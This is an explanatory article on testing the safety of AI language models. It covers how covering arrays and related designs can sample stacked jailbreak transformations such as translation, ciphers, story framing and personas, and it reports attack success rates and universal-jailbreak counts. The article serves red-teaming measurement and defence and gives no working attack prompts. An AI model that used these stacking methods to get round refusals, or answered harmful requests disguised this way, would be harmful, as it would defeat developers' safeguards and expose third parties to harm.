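# Combinatorial coverage of combined attack transformations in AI model safety testing

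## Why stacked prompt transformations cannot all be tested

Developers train AI language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a phishing campaign. But a model that refuses a request in plain English may answer it if someone translates it, encodes it or places it in a story. Safety testers therefore rewrite harmful requests and record which versions the model answers, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. People in the field call a rewrite that works a jailbreak, and the search for such weaknesses red-teaming.

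A transformation is a rule or model call that rewrites a request while keeping its aim. Testers can apply several transformations to one request in a stated order, forming a stack whose depth is the number of transformations. Attackers build stacks too. In the red-teaming challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), role-play appeared in combined attacks 331 times, more often than any other technique. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers, for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. These range from single mechanisms to combinations of several strategies.

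Testing transformations only one at a time misses much of what attackers do, but testing every stack would exhaust the budget almost immediately. Combinatorial coverage is a compromise borrowed from software testing. It mainly uses covering arrays, which are short tables of tests in which every pair or triple of options appears at least once.

### How a test runs

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, ran a test simple enough to serve as the standard example. They began with 520 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions in plain English. A request here means one harmful task before any transformation. They then wrote twelve transformations, each of which calls a language model with instructions on how to rewrite its input. They sent the results to three targets (DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo), where a target means the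 model under test together with any defence around it. These models are old now, but the researchers chose them partly because a stricter model might block every weak transformation and leave nothing to compare.

A judge, which can be a model or a person, then decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. Bugnot and colleagues used a model that counted a response as a success only if it was unsafe and served the aim of the original request. Without the second condition, a garbled prompt that drew out something objectionable but unrelated to the request would count as a success.

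The attack success rate is the share of single attempts that the judge counts as successful. For one stack and one try per request:

attack success rate = successful responses ÷ requests tried

Singly, most of the twelve transformations did poorly. Their average rate was 11.9% on DeepSeek, 14.8% on GPT-3.5 and 7.0% on GPT-4. Fiction was the exception, with 63.1%, 69.9% and 46.6%. (The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds is a different quantity, and usually a larger one.)

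Such a percentage is an estimate that depends on which requests the tester happened to use, as well as on the target. In *h4rm3l*, which presents a programming language for writing attacks as chains of text transformations, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) defined the rate as an expected value over a whole distribution of harmful requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) go further in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They argue that a rate has a definite meaning only once the tester has fixed a threat model, which states what counts as success, which requests are of interest and what the attacker may do.

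The judge adds an error of its own. Suppose the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes, and it wrongly passes a share FPR of failures. Then, on average:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets, both with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge overcounts on one target and undercounts on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The same can happen with two stacks on a single target if the judge grades stories well and half-decoded text badly. Judges make many mistakes. The one Doumbouya and colleagues used agreed with the human consensus on 78% of responses, compared with 93% for individual human annotators.

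### The classes of transformation

Most transformations in the literature fall into six classes:

- **Language:** translate the request, or mix several languages in it.
- **Encoding:** replace the text with a cipher, a computer encoding or altered characters.
- **Rewording:** express the same request in different, often milder, words.
- **Framing:** set the request inside something else, such as a story or an unfinished document.
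- **Persona:** give the model a role in which answering would seem normal.
- **Output format:** ask for the answer in a particular form, such as code or a table.

The borders between transformations are partly a matter of taste. Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, divide published attacks into "atomic" units, but warn that these overlap and that many attacks use several at once. They group translation and encoding with code and markup. Where the borders fall hardly matters for classifying a library's contents, but it affects the number of possible stacks, which depends on how many separate transformations the tester recognises and which of them can be combined.

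### The growth in numbers

Twelve transformations, each used at most once, can form 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 = 11,880 different stacks of four. Order counts because encoding a text and then translating it is a different operation from translating it first.

| Depth | Ordered stacks | Prompts per target with 520 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6,240 |
| 2 | 132 | 68,640 |
| 3 | 1,320 | 686,400 |
| 4 | 11,880 | 6,177,600 |

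Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair of transformations on three targets and stopped there because of the cost of longer chains. The 132 pairs required 205,920 target responses, each of which needs one verdict on safety and another on intent. Rewriting the prompts also takes model calls. These counts exclude repeat runs, which are hard to avoid because a transformation that is itself a model call can produce different text each time, and the target can answer the same text differently. Testing every chain of three transformations just once on a single target would take more than three times as many target calls as their entire study of pairs.

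A library of twelve is also small. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied 912 strategies, mined from a public collection, to 125 requests, which produced 114,000 prompts. This covered every combination of strategy and request, but with only one strategy per prompt. Testing every ordered pair of those strategies on the same requests would take about 104 million prompts. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, started from a public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics, and calculated that combining one request with two tactics gives over 8 trillion possible instructions. Their experiments ran for 10,000 trials each, so they wanted an algorithm that learns which combinations to try instead of choosing them at random.

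The best recent illustration comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tested the safeguards of leading models in the summer of 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for instance as a gap to fill in a document. Another 21 add something around it, such as a persona or an appeal to authority; 17 change the text or turn it into another medium; and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. (They keep the word "transformation" for the group of 17. The wider sense covers personas and frames too.) An attack uses one carrier, any selection of the 21 additions, at most one of the 17 changes and at most one follow-up. Multiplied out, that is

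23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6 billion

before anyone strikes out the combinations that do not fit together. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants at over 10⁸. Nearly all of the growth comes from the 21 additions, which look harmless on a list because each is a simple yes or no. Two to the power of 21 is about 2.1 million.

That total is already severely restricted, because Timm and colleagues allow only one text or media change per attack. They do this because chains of changes tend to produce prompts that the target cannot parse. The limit is sensible, but it also excludes stacks such as translation followed by encryption, which Bugnot and colleagues did test. Any rule that reduces the number of combinations requires assuming that certain stacks are not worth testing.

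Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 of the 10⁸ variants, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 specified by hand by an experienced red-teamer. They had 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains of harm. Running all 1,500 variants on every request against four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts, more than they could run, so they tested in stages. They first tried every variant on 8 requests per domain. Variants that succeeded on at least half of these were tried on 24 new requests in that domain, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tried on all 72. The first stage alone took 240,000 prompts and covered at most 0.0015% of the variants.

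### What the sample is for

Evaluators cannot test every stack of transformations, so they have to choose a sample, and a good choice depends on what they want to find out. They could be trying to measure at least three different quantities, and a sample that suits one can be nearly useless for another.

An evaluator can easily estimate the average success rate over a defined population of stacks. If the evaluator draws 1,000 pairs of stack and request at random and tries each once, the estimate will fall within about 3 percentage points of the true average 19 times out of 20. This margin is practically the same whether the population holds 68,640 pairs or 8 trillion, which is also why opinion polls work. Choosing the population takes more thought. In the library of twelve, 89% of all stacks up to depth four have depth exactly four, so an average over all of them mostly reflects long stacks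 that an attacker may rarely build. An evaluator who cares about realistic use has to weight the stacks and justify the weights.

Benchmarks for comparing products usually report a figure of this kind. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes measuring a system's safety without attacks, measuring it again under a standard suite of attacks, and reporting the difference as a "Resilience Gap". Because the gap is an average over the suite, it depends on which attacks are included. This is a good reason for the consortium's later decision to begin from a taxonomy, which MLCommons (2026) presents as the basis for reproducible jailbreak testing.

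An evaluator may instead want to find the worst stack, since an attacker needs only one dependable method. Timm and colleagues count "universal jailbreaks", variants that succeed on over 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Their random pool contained 63 against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's pool, half the size, contained 385 and 231. Random drawing was therefore far less effective than experience at finding bad cases, though only the random pool provides information about a typical variant.

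Neither pool produced a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. No successes in 1,000 random draws suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of variants are universal. In a space of 10⁸ variants, some 300,000 could still be universal. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the leaderboard as a floor, "not a clean bill of health".

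A search for the worst case is also unusually sensitive to noise because it selects extremes. A variant with a true success rate of only 30% will succeed in at least 4 out of 8 screening attempts about one time in five, which is why the retest on fresh requests matters. The judge's errors, by contrast, tend to lower the measured success rate. In the validation by Timm and colleagues, the automated judge missed 23.6% of true successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates held for every variant, one that worked on every request would score about 76%, just above the threshold. In biology, where the judge missed a third of true successes, it would fall below the threshold. The misses must vary between variants, since an earlier Grok model showed ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, the published counts are probably too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

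Other evaluators want a list of the combinations on which the model fails, usually so they can fix those failures. For this purpose, a hundred successful attacks that all rely on the same persona are worth little more than one. Timm and colleagues face the same problem when they estimate the resources needed to find a jailbreak, and they discount near-duplicates according to how many building blocks two variants share. To produce a useful list, the tests should include each combination of interest, even if only once or twice. They don't need to match how often each combination occurs in the population, so their raw success rate may be a poor estimate of any average. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a related distinction between red-teaming used for measurement and red-teaming used as an "existence proof", for which one real example is enough.

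Covering arrays are a tool for finding combinations that fail. Whether they are worth using for this depends on two facts about models that cannot be established by counting combinations.

Whether a small test set can find most failures depends partly on how many transformations must combine to cause one. If most failures need only one or two particular transformations, a small set that contains every pair will trigger most of them, even if billions of longer stacks exist. If failures often depend on four or five specific transformations in a specific order, that set will miss many of them.

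The other question is whether a stack's success can be predicted from its parts. Against DeepSeek's model, Bugnot and colleagues measured success rates of 6.2% for translation alone and 7.7% for a prompt built from worked examples. Together, the two might succeed on roughly 14% of requests, 8%, 40%, or almost none if one interferes with the other. A tester has to run the combinations unless some simple rule predicts their success rates correctly most of the time. With such a rule, the tester could measure twelve transformations and calculate the rates for the other 13,332 stacks up to depth four.

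## Covering arrays: testing every pair or triple in few tests

If most failures need only one or two particular transformations, a tester wants a set of stacks that together contain every pair. One stack can hold many pairs, so the set can be very small. For example, twelve transformations that are each on or off and always run in the same order form 2¹² = 4,096 stacks, but seven well-chosen ones contain every pair.

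To find such a set, the tester describes a stack as a row of slots. A slot is one position in the stack, such as language, and its levels are the options there, including "none". (Testing theory says "factor" for slot.)

### An array small enough to check by hand

Four slots with two levels each allow 16 stacks. The five tests below cover every pair, where 1 means a transformation is on and 0 means it is off.

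| Test | Translation | Story | Persona | Table format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

You can check this by reading down any two columns. The translation and story columns give 00, 11, 11, 10 and 01, which include all four combinations, and so do the other five pairs of columns. The tests need to include combinations where a transformation is off, because a persona might block a failure that translation causes on its own.

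A table like this is a covering array. *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing* (Kampel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that surveys the theory, gives the standard definition. A covering array CA(N; t, k, v) has N rows (the tests), k columns (the slots) and v levels in each column. In any t columns, each of the vᵗ possible combinations of levels appears in at least one row. The number t is the strength of the array. The table above is a CA(5; 2, 4, 2).

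A set of tests that doesn't cover every combination can still be measured by its t-way coverage, which is the share of combinations of levels from any t slots that appear in at least one test. The five tests have a 2-way coverage of 100%. They also happen to contain 20 of the 32 three-way combinations, so their 3-way coverage is 62.5%.

A covering array can cover more pairs than choosing a baseline and changing one slot at a time, with the same number of tests. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) compares the two approaches on a model of telephone calls with four slots of three levels each: the type of call, who pays, how the caller connects and how the call ends. There are 81 possible calls and 54 pairs of levels from different slots. Changing one slot at a time takes nine tests and covers 30 of the pairs, while a covering array of nine tests covers all 54.

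Each of those nine tests contains six pairs, and nine times six is exactly 54, so no pair appears twice. The set is therefore an orthogonal array, in which every combination appears equally often, whereas a covering array only requires each to appear at least once. Because of this balance, the tests with a story and the tests without one contain the same mix of everything else, so the difference between their average success rates is a fair estimate of the story's effect.

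But orthogonal arrays exist only for certain sizes, and the number of tests has to be a multiple of vᵗ, often a large one. Four on/off slots need eight tests, compared with five for the covering array in the table above. In that table, "both on" appears twice for each pair of columns and the other combinations appear once. Twelve on/off slots need 16 tests with an orthogonal array and seven with a covering array. According to Kampel's history of the field, software testers started with Latin squares (the grids behind Sudoku) in the 1980s and moved to orthogonal arrays in the early 1990s. They then stopped requiring every combination to appear equally often, since a single appearance is enough to trigger a fault.

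### How small an array can be

Any t slots have vᵗ combinations of levels, and each test covers only one of them, so a covering array needs at least vᵗ tests. For pairs of on/off slots, that means at least 4 tests.

For that case, pairs of two-level slots, the exact answer has been common knowledge among mathematicians since the early 1970s, when Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, found it. With N tests, the largest possible number of slots is

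k = C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Six tests can handle C(5, 3) = 10 slots and seven can handle C(6, 4) = 15, so twelve slots need seven tests.

For N = 7, the construction turns every transformation off in test 1. Each transformation is off in exactly two of the other six tests and on in the remaining four, and no two transformations share the same two "off" tests. There are 15 ways to choose two tests out of six, which gives the limit of 15 slots. Any two transformations then appear in all four on/off combinations. Test 1 has both off. Because their "off" tests differ, some test has the first on and the second off, and another has the reverse. At least one of the two is off in at most four of the six tests, so both are on in at least two.

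Using so few tests requires deep stacks. In this array, the six later tests turn on an average of eight of the twelve transformations. Timm and colleagues set a rule of one text or media change per attack to keep prompts readable, and a stack of eight could easily break it. Swapping on and off helps somewhat. With a good choice of columns, it gives six stacks of four transformations and one of all twelve, but 30 of the 66 pairs then occur together only in the stack of twelve, which is probably too deep to be useful.

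In Kampel's definition, a combination induces a failure if every test that contains it fails, whatever the other slots hold. He also assumes that the system gives the same output for the same input. Under those two assumptions, a covering array of strength 2 is certain to trigger any failure that a pair causes. A language model that reads a prompt after eight rewrites may violate both. Testers can reduce the problem by putting transformations that shouldn't be combined in the same slot, so that each test uses at most one of them.

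For most other arrays, there is no exact formula, only bounds. The basic upper bound comes from an argument about random tables, which Sarkar and Colbourn (2016) set out in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*. Fill a table of N tests at random, with every level equally likely:

1. One test contains a given combination of t levels with probability v⁻ᵗ, so it misses the combination with probability 1 − v⁻ᵗ.
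2. All N tests miss it with probability (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ᴺ.
3. There are C(k, t) · vᵗ combinations to cover. The expected number that the table misses is therefore C(k, t) · vᵗ · (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ᴺ.
4. The number missed is always a whole number. If its average over all tables is below 1, at least one table must miss none, and that table is a covering array.

Twelve on/off slots form 66 pairs with 4 settings each, giving 264 combinations to cover. A random test misses any given combination with probability ¾, so the expected number still missed is 1.12 after 19 tests and 0.84 after 20. Because the latter is below 1, an array of 20 tests that covers every combination must exist. That is nearly three times the optimum of 7, but far fewer than the 4,096 tests needed to try every setting of all twelve slots.

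By the same formula, seven random stacks would cover about 87% of the 264 combinations on average, and 20 would cover 99.7%. Random sampling therefore loses less coverage than one might expect, at least when every slot has two levels. A covering array adds the last few percent and guarantees that all 264 combinations are covered.

### What makes an array grow

Solving the inequality for N gives a size of roughly

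N ≈ vᵗ · ln(C(k, t) · vᵗ)

The strength t is an exponent, but the number of slots k appears only inside the logarithm, so adding slots requires few extra tests. Ten tests cover all pairs of up to 126 on/off slots, and 14 tests are enough for 1,716. The growth could not be much slower than logarithmic. Two slots with identical columns would never show different levels in the same test, so all columns have to differ, and N tests allow only vᴺ different columns.

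Strength is expensive by comparison. For 20 on/off slots, which form 1,048,576 stacks, the numbers are:

| Strength | Combinations to cover | Smallest known array | Random-table guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 760 | 8 (optimal) | 24 |
| 3 | 9,120 | 18 | 69 |
| 4 | 77,520 | 39 | 175 |

The sizes for strengths 3 and 4 are the best known bounds that Kampel lists. At strength 3, increasing the number of slots from 20 to 100 raises the best known size only from 18 to 33 tests. Covering quadruples instead of triples with 20 slots more than doubles the best known size. More levels per slot also require more tests. With five levels per slot, covering all pairs takes at least 25 tests, all triples at least 125, and all quadruples at least 625.

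Sarkar and Colbourn tightened the random argument by allowing the table a few gaps and filling them afterwards. For twelve slots, some table of 15 tests misses at most three combinations, and adding one test for each brings the total to 18 instead of 20. The saving matters more for large arrays. For 54 slots with three levels at strength 6, the original argument guarantees an array of 17,236 tests, and the smallest array anyone had built had 17,197. The improved argument gives 13,162, with 12,402 random tests and 760 added to fill the gaps. A jailbreak library doesn't need strength 6, but it is a little surprising that a mostly random table is almost a quarter smaller than the best deliberate construction of the time.

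### Building an array one test at a time

The random argument shows that a small array exists without identifying one. Cohen and colleagues wrote a program called AETG (Automatic Efficient Test Generator) that builds arrays greedily. It adds one test at a time, each time looking for the test that covers the most new combinations.

There is always a next test that covers at least 1/v² of the missing pairs, where v is the number of options per slot. A random test contains any given pair with probability 1/v², so it covers that fraction of the missing pairs on average, and at least one test must do as well as the average. With twelve on/off slots, choosing such a test each time removes at least a quarter of the missing pairs, so their number falls from 264 to at most 198, then 148, then 111. Since the number is always whole, it reaches zero after at most 17 tests.

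Finding the very best next test means comparing every possible stack. With ten slots of eight levels there are more than a billion, and a program that Kampel ran to do this took over eleven hours to build the array. AETG examines only 50 candidates for each test. For pairs, it works like this:

1. Find the slot and level that occur in the most uncovered pairs, and fix that level.
2. Put the remaining slots in a random order.
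3. Go through them in that order. Give each slot the level that forms the most new pairs with the levels already fixed.
4. Repeat this to get 50 candidates, and keep the one that covers the most new pairs.
5. Start again with the next test, until no pair is missing.

Considering more than 50 candidates made little difference. Running the whole procedure with 50 different random seeds and keeping the smallest result sometimes reduced the size by another 10 to 20%.

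Greedy methods can still produce more tests than necessary because they don't look ahead, as the four-slot example shows. The first two tests in the table, 0000 and 1110, cover six new pairs each. The third, 1101, covers five, the most any test could add at that point. The fourth, 1011, adds four, but a greedy method would choose 0011 instead because it adds five. Only two combinations are then missing: translation without a story, and a story without translation. One test can't cover both, so the method ends up with six tests instead of five. In this example, that happens however it breaks ties.

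In larger cases, the greedy search needs only a few more tests than the optimum. In Kampel's experiments, the full search needed 10 tests to cover every pair of settings for 12 on/off slots, where the optimum is 7, and 11 tests for 24 slots, where the optimum is 8. His memory-saving variant, which processes the combinations in separate slices, happened to do better on 12 slots, with 8 tests, but it did worse than the full search on nearly everything except pairs of on/off slots.

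The density algorithm, which Sarkar and Colbourn describe as the efficient form of this argument, keeps the guarantee without searching through candidates. It constructs a test that covers at least as many missing combinations as a random test would on average. It can do this one slot at a time, by calculating how many missing combinations the test would cover on average with each possible level if the remaining slots were filled at random.

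Building one test at a time suits testers who may run out of money, because the early tests cover most of the combinations. With twelve slots, the guarantee alone means the first seven tests can cover at least 87% of the pairs. The last few tests typically cover only one or two missing combinations each.

### Adding one slot at a time

The other common approach, In-Parameter-Order or IPO, starts with a complete array for a few slots and widens it. NIST's *Pairwise Testing and Beyond*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a small example with two slots of two levels and one of three. With persona and story as the two-level slots and language as the third, the result looks like this:

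| Test | Persona | Story | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | none |
| 2 | off | on | translated |
| 3 | on | off | mixed |
| 4 | on | on | none |
| 5 | on | off | translated |
| 6 | off | on | mixed |

The method begins with the four combinations of persona and story, which fill the first two columns of tests 1 to 4. The next step, called horizontal growth, adds the language column and gives each existing test the level that covers the most new pairs. Language forms twelve pairs with the other two slots, and the four tests now cover eight of them.

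Vertical growth adds tests to cover the four missing pairs. Test 5 covers two of them, "persona on, translated" and "story off, translated", and test 6 covers the other two. Testing every stack would take twelve tests, but six is the minimum for covering every pair here, because story and language alone have 2 × 3 = 6 combinations.

*IPOG* (Lei, Kacker and colleagues) extended the method from pairs to any strength t. IPOG starts with all combinations of the first t slots and then adds the other slots one by one. During vertical growth, it puts each missing combination into an existing test with suitable blank entries, and adds a new test only if there is none. Later combinations can fill the blanks in the new test.

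As new jailbreaks appear, the tester can conveniently extend an array by adding a slot instead of redesigning it. But old results carry over only for tests that get "none" in the new slot, because any other level changes the prompt.

Later versions produce smaller arrays. Forbes, Lawrence and colleagues (2008), in *Refining the In-Parameter-Order Strategy for Constructing Covering Arrays*, cut the size by about 5%. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015), in *Improving IPOG's Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme*, changed the order in which the algorithm handles missing combinations, which reduced the number of tests for many real systems. These fast methods still produce larger arrays than the best known ones. In Kampel's comparison, a variant called IPOG-F needed 13 tests to cover all pairs of 100 on/off slots, where 10 is optimal. For triples of the same slots, it needed 45, while the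 best known array has 33.

Few testers need to program this themselves. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's guide, *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), comes with free NIST software for generating arrays. They explain that only a handful of earlier tools went beyond pairs, and that most of those could take impractically long. NIST also publishes a library of ready-made arrays for slots that all have the same number of levels. If the slots differ, a tester can choose an array that fits the slot with the most levels, then substitute any real level wherever a smaller slot calls for one that doesn't exist. The result still covers every required combination, but it will often be larger than an array generated for those specific slots.

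### Unequal slots

Real libraries rarely have the same number of options in every slot. A mixed-level covering array allows each slot its own number, and it needs at least as many tests as the product of the t largest numbers. When two slots have many more options than the rest, they almost entirely determine how many tests are needed to cover all pairs. TCAS, one of the models on which Kampel tested his algorithms, has two slots with ten options each and several with few. The two large slots have 100 combinations, and his best array for pairs had exactly 100 tests.

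In the jailbreak building blocks of Timm and colleagues, the two largest slots are the 23 carriers and the 18 options for a text or media change (including no change). If every combination were valid, covering all pairs would take at least 23 × 18 = 414 tests. The 21 yes-or-no additions pushed the number of stacks into the billions but do not raise this minimum, whereas one more carrier would raise it by 18.

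Random sampling also does worse here than with on/off slots, because a random stack has only a 1 in 414 chance of containing any particular carrier and change together. A thousand stacks drawn uniformly would miss about 37 of the 414 combinations on average. A covering array is therefore worth building for a model of this shape if the tester wants to see every carrier with every change.

### Forbidden combinations

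Some levels cannot occur together. In the telephone model, callers could not make international calls to toll-free numbers. Deleting tests that contain a forbidden pair from a finished array can leave permitted pairs uncovered. In the nine-test array, every pair appears only once, so deleting the test with the forbidden pair also removes five permitted pairs. No single valid test can restore all five, because a test containing all five would also contain the forbidden pair. Cohen and colleagues needed ten tests for the restricted model, one more than before, although it had fewer pairs to cover.

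Generators must therefore be given the rules before they start. AETG, for example, can take them as a list of disallowed tests. When modelling the attacks, the tester has to decide which stacks of transformations to rule out and how to handle the order of the transformations, which an ordinary covering array treats as fixed.

### Extra strength where it matters

If a tester suspects that a few slots interact more than the others, a variable-strength covering array can cover those slots at a higher strength and the rest at a lower one. With twelve on/off slots, covering all pairs takes seven tests. If the tester also wants all eight combinations of three particular slots, the minimum rises to eight. Covering all triples of the twelve slots would take more, since Kampel shows that even eleven slots need twelve tests.

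AETG handles this with what Cohen and colleagues call subrelations. The program first builds tests for the important slots at the higher strength and then uses them as partly filled rows when it builds the full array. Testers can also supply complete tests, which the program includes unchanged. A red team might supply the stacks that broke an earlier version of the model.

Another way to reinforce an array is to cover each combination several times, which makes sense when the target may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) extends the random-table argument to these arrays.

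### How hard it is to find the smallest array

Kampel found that no one had proved that finding the smallest covering array is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, though many papers say it is, including one of his own. These papers usually cite a 1988 result by Seroussi and Bshouty about on/off arrays where the tester specifies which groups of slots to cover. That problem is NP-hard, but an ordinary covering array has to cover every group of t slots, and a special case can be easier than the general problem.

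According to his survey, the construction from the 1970s is an efficient method for pairs of two-level slots. For all other ordinary arrays, with equal or mixed levels, nobody had found an efficient method as of 2024 or proved that none can be expected. The problem for variable-strength arrays is NP-hard in general because it includes the problem of Seroussi and Bshouty.

Forbidden pairs make the problem harder. With three or more levels per slot, deciding whether any valid test exists is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are easy to check). With two levels, that question is easy, but finding the smallest array is still NP-hard.

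The greedy step, finding the test that covers the most combinations from a list, is NP-complete when the list is arbitrary. But the lists that arise while a program builds an array are constrained. For example, if an array has no test with both a story and translation, it also lacks every larger combination that includes both. It was also unknown whether the step is still hard for such lists.

A tester can still get a usable array for a library of a dozen transformations in seconds. A smaller array is worth looking for because every stack in it has to run on every request and every target. With the 520 requests and three targets that Bugnot and colleagues used, seven stacks would require 4,680 fewer responses than ten.

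## Describing a library of transformations as a test model

Before building a covering array, the tester has to choose the slots and levels. Twelve on/off slots are a poor model for a library of twelve transformations, though the obvious one, because the standard seven-test array has one test with everything off and six that apply many transformations at once. No test applies only one, two or three. If the target refuses a request after eight rewrites, the tester can't tell whether its safety training worked or the text had become unreadable.

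On/off slots also allow stacks that make no sense, such as one that asks for the answer only as code and only as a table. Kuhn and colleagues deal with the same problem in a settings file for Android phones. Treating its 35 options as on/off slots would give 34 billion combinations, including phones whose keyboard is both hidden and visible. Because many of the options are alternatives to each other, they can be grouped into nine slots, which give 172,800 combinations, and 29 tests cover every pair.

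### Slots with exclusive levels

The same grouping works for transformations. Each slot holds alternatives, of which a stack uses at most one. Here is a library of twelve transformations in five slots:

| Slot | Levels |
|---|---|
| Language | none, common language, rare language, mixed languages |
| Encoding | none, cipher, computer encoding, altered characters |
| Framing | none, story, unfinished document |
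| Persona | none, expert, fictional character |
| Output format | none, code, table |

There are 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 stacks, counting the one with no transformations. The number of pairs of levels is:

- language with encoding: 4 × 4 = 16
- language or encoding with one of the other three slots: 6 × (4 × 3) = 72
- the other three slots with each other: 3 × (3 × 3) = 27

That makes 115 pairs. In 57 of them both levels are real transformations, and the rest include at least one "none".

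Language and encoding alone have 16 combinations, so a pairwise array needs at least 16 tests. Sixteen are also enough. An orthogonal array of that size covers five slots with four levels each, and as Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, notes, reducing the number of levels in a slot never increases the number of tests required. The tester just replaces the surplus fourth level in the last three slots with a real one. Replacing it with "none" keeps the stacks short:

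| Test | Language | Encoding | Framing | Persona | Format | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | – | cipher | story | character | – | 3 |
| 3 | – | computer | document | – | code | 3 |
| 4 | – | altered | – | expert | table | 3 |
| 5 | common | – | story | expert | code | 4 |
| 6 | common | cipher | – | – | table | 3 |
| 7 | common | computer | – | character | – | 3 |
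| 8 | common | altered | document | – | – | 3 |
| 9 | rare | – | document | character | table | 4 |
| 10 | rare | cipher | – | – | code | 3 |
| 11 | rare | computer | – | expert | – | 3 |
| 12 | rare | altered | story | – | – | 3 |
| 13 | mixed | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| 14 | mixed | cipher | document | expert | – | 4 |
| 15 | mixed | computer | story | – | table | 4 |
| 16 | mixed | altered | – | character | code | 4 |

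Test 1 is the plain request, which serves as a baseline. The average depth is three. Only test 13 uses a transformation on its own, so a tester needs eleven more tests to try each of the twelve alone, for a total of 27.

A three-way array needs at least 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 tests. The exact minimum may be higher, but 64 tests are enough, because an orthogonal array of that size covers every three-way combination of values for up to six four-level slots. Running the 520 AdvBench requests through 16 stacks takes 8,320 prompts per target, 48 stacks take 24,960, and all 432 would take 224,640.

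Twelve transformations form 66 pairs, but grouping them into slots excludes the nine pairs whose members share a slot, such as a cipher followed by a computer encoding. If one of these pairs matters, the tester can add it to that slot as a separate level.

### Limiting the depth

Exclusive slots limit the depth to the number of slots, which may still be too deep. The 16 tests above happen to stay within a limit of four. A limit of three requires a few more tests. Each transformation has nine or ten possible partners in other slots and meets at most two of them in a test, so it has to appear in at least five tests. The twelve transformations therefore need at least 60 appearances in total, and a test holds at most three, so at least 20 tests are needed. Twenty are enough to cover all 115 pairs. With a limit of two, each test covers at most one pair of transformations, and the minimum rises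 to 57 tests.

| Greatest depth allowed | Tests needed to cover every pair |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 57 |

Francetić (2014), in *Covering Arrays with Row Limit*, studies arrays of this kind in general, treating a slot set to "none" as an empty cell. For a fixed limit w and v real transformations in each of k slots, the size approaches

N ≈ vᵗ · C(k, t) / C(w, t)

as k grows. This grows like kᵗ, whereas an ordinary covering array grows only with the logarithm of k. For example, with at most four transformations per stack, twelve on/off slots need at least 12 tests and 24 slots need at least 48. Without the limit, the numbers are seven and eight. So a tester who insists on short stacks loses much of the economy that makes covering arrays attractive for large libraries. Logarithmic growth returns only if the limit rises in proportion to the number of slots, which defeats its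 purpose.

### The order of the transformations

The table of 16 tests lists which transformations run but not their order. Order matters whenever two of them rewrite the same words. A translator can translate a plain request, but if the request has already been enciphered, it may copy the text unchanged or turn it into nonsense.

A sequence covering array is a set of orderings in which any t items appear in every possible relative order, with or without other items between them. For pairs, two orderings are always enough: any list and its reverse. For triples of four items, Kuhn and colleagues give six orderings instead of the 24 possible ones. With A for translation, B for rewording, C for a story and D for a persona, they are:

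ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB

If D is ignored, the six orderings contain A, B and C as ABC, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA and ACB, which are all the possible orders. The same holds for the other three groups of three. No smaller set would work, because three items have 3! = 6 orders and each ordering contains only one of them. In general, covering every order of t items takes at least t! orderings, and *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* (2024) adds that an array of exactly that size covers every sequence of t items exactly once.

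In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues used these six orderings to test a language model, though not for jailbreaks. They rearranged the four answer options of multiple-choice questions and checked whether GPT-3.5 Turbo still chose the same answer. For several questions, the model changed its answer in at least half of the rearranged versions. Reordering stacked transformations can change every word of the prompt, while shuffling answer options leaves each option's wording intact, so there is even less reason to assume that the order of transformations doesn't matter.

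Sequence covering arrays can't replace the slot model, however. Sixteen of the 479 million possible orderings of twelve items are enough to cover every three-way order, but each of the sixteen contains all twelve items. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012), who developed the method for systems with several communication and sensor inputs, assume that each event occurs exactly once. Applying the method directly to a library of twelve transformations would produce stacks of depth twelve.

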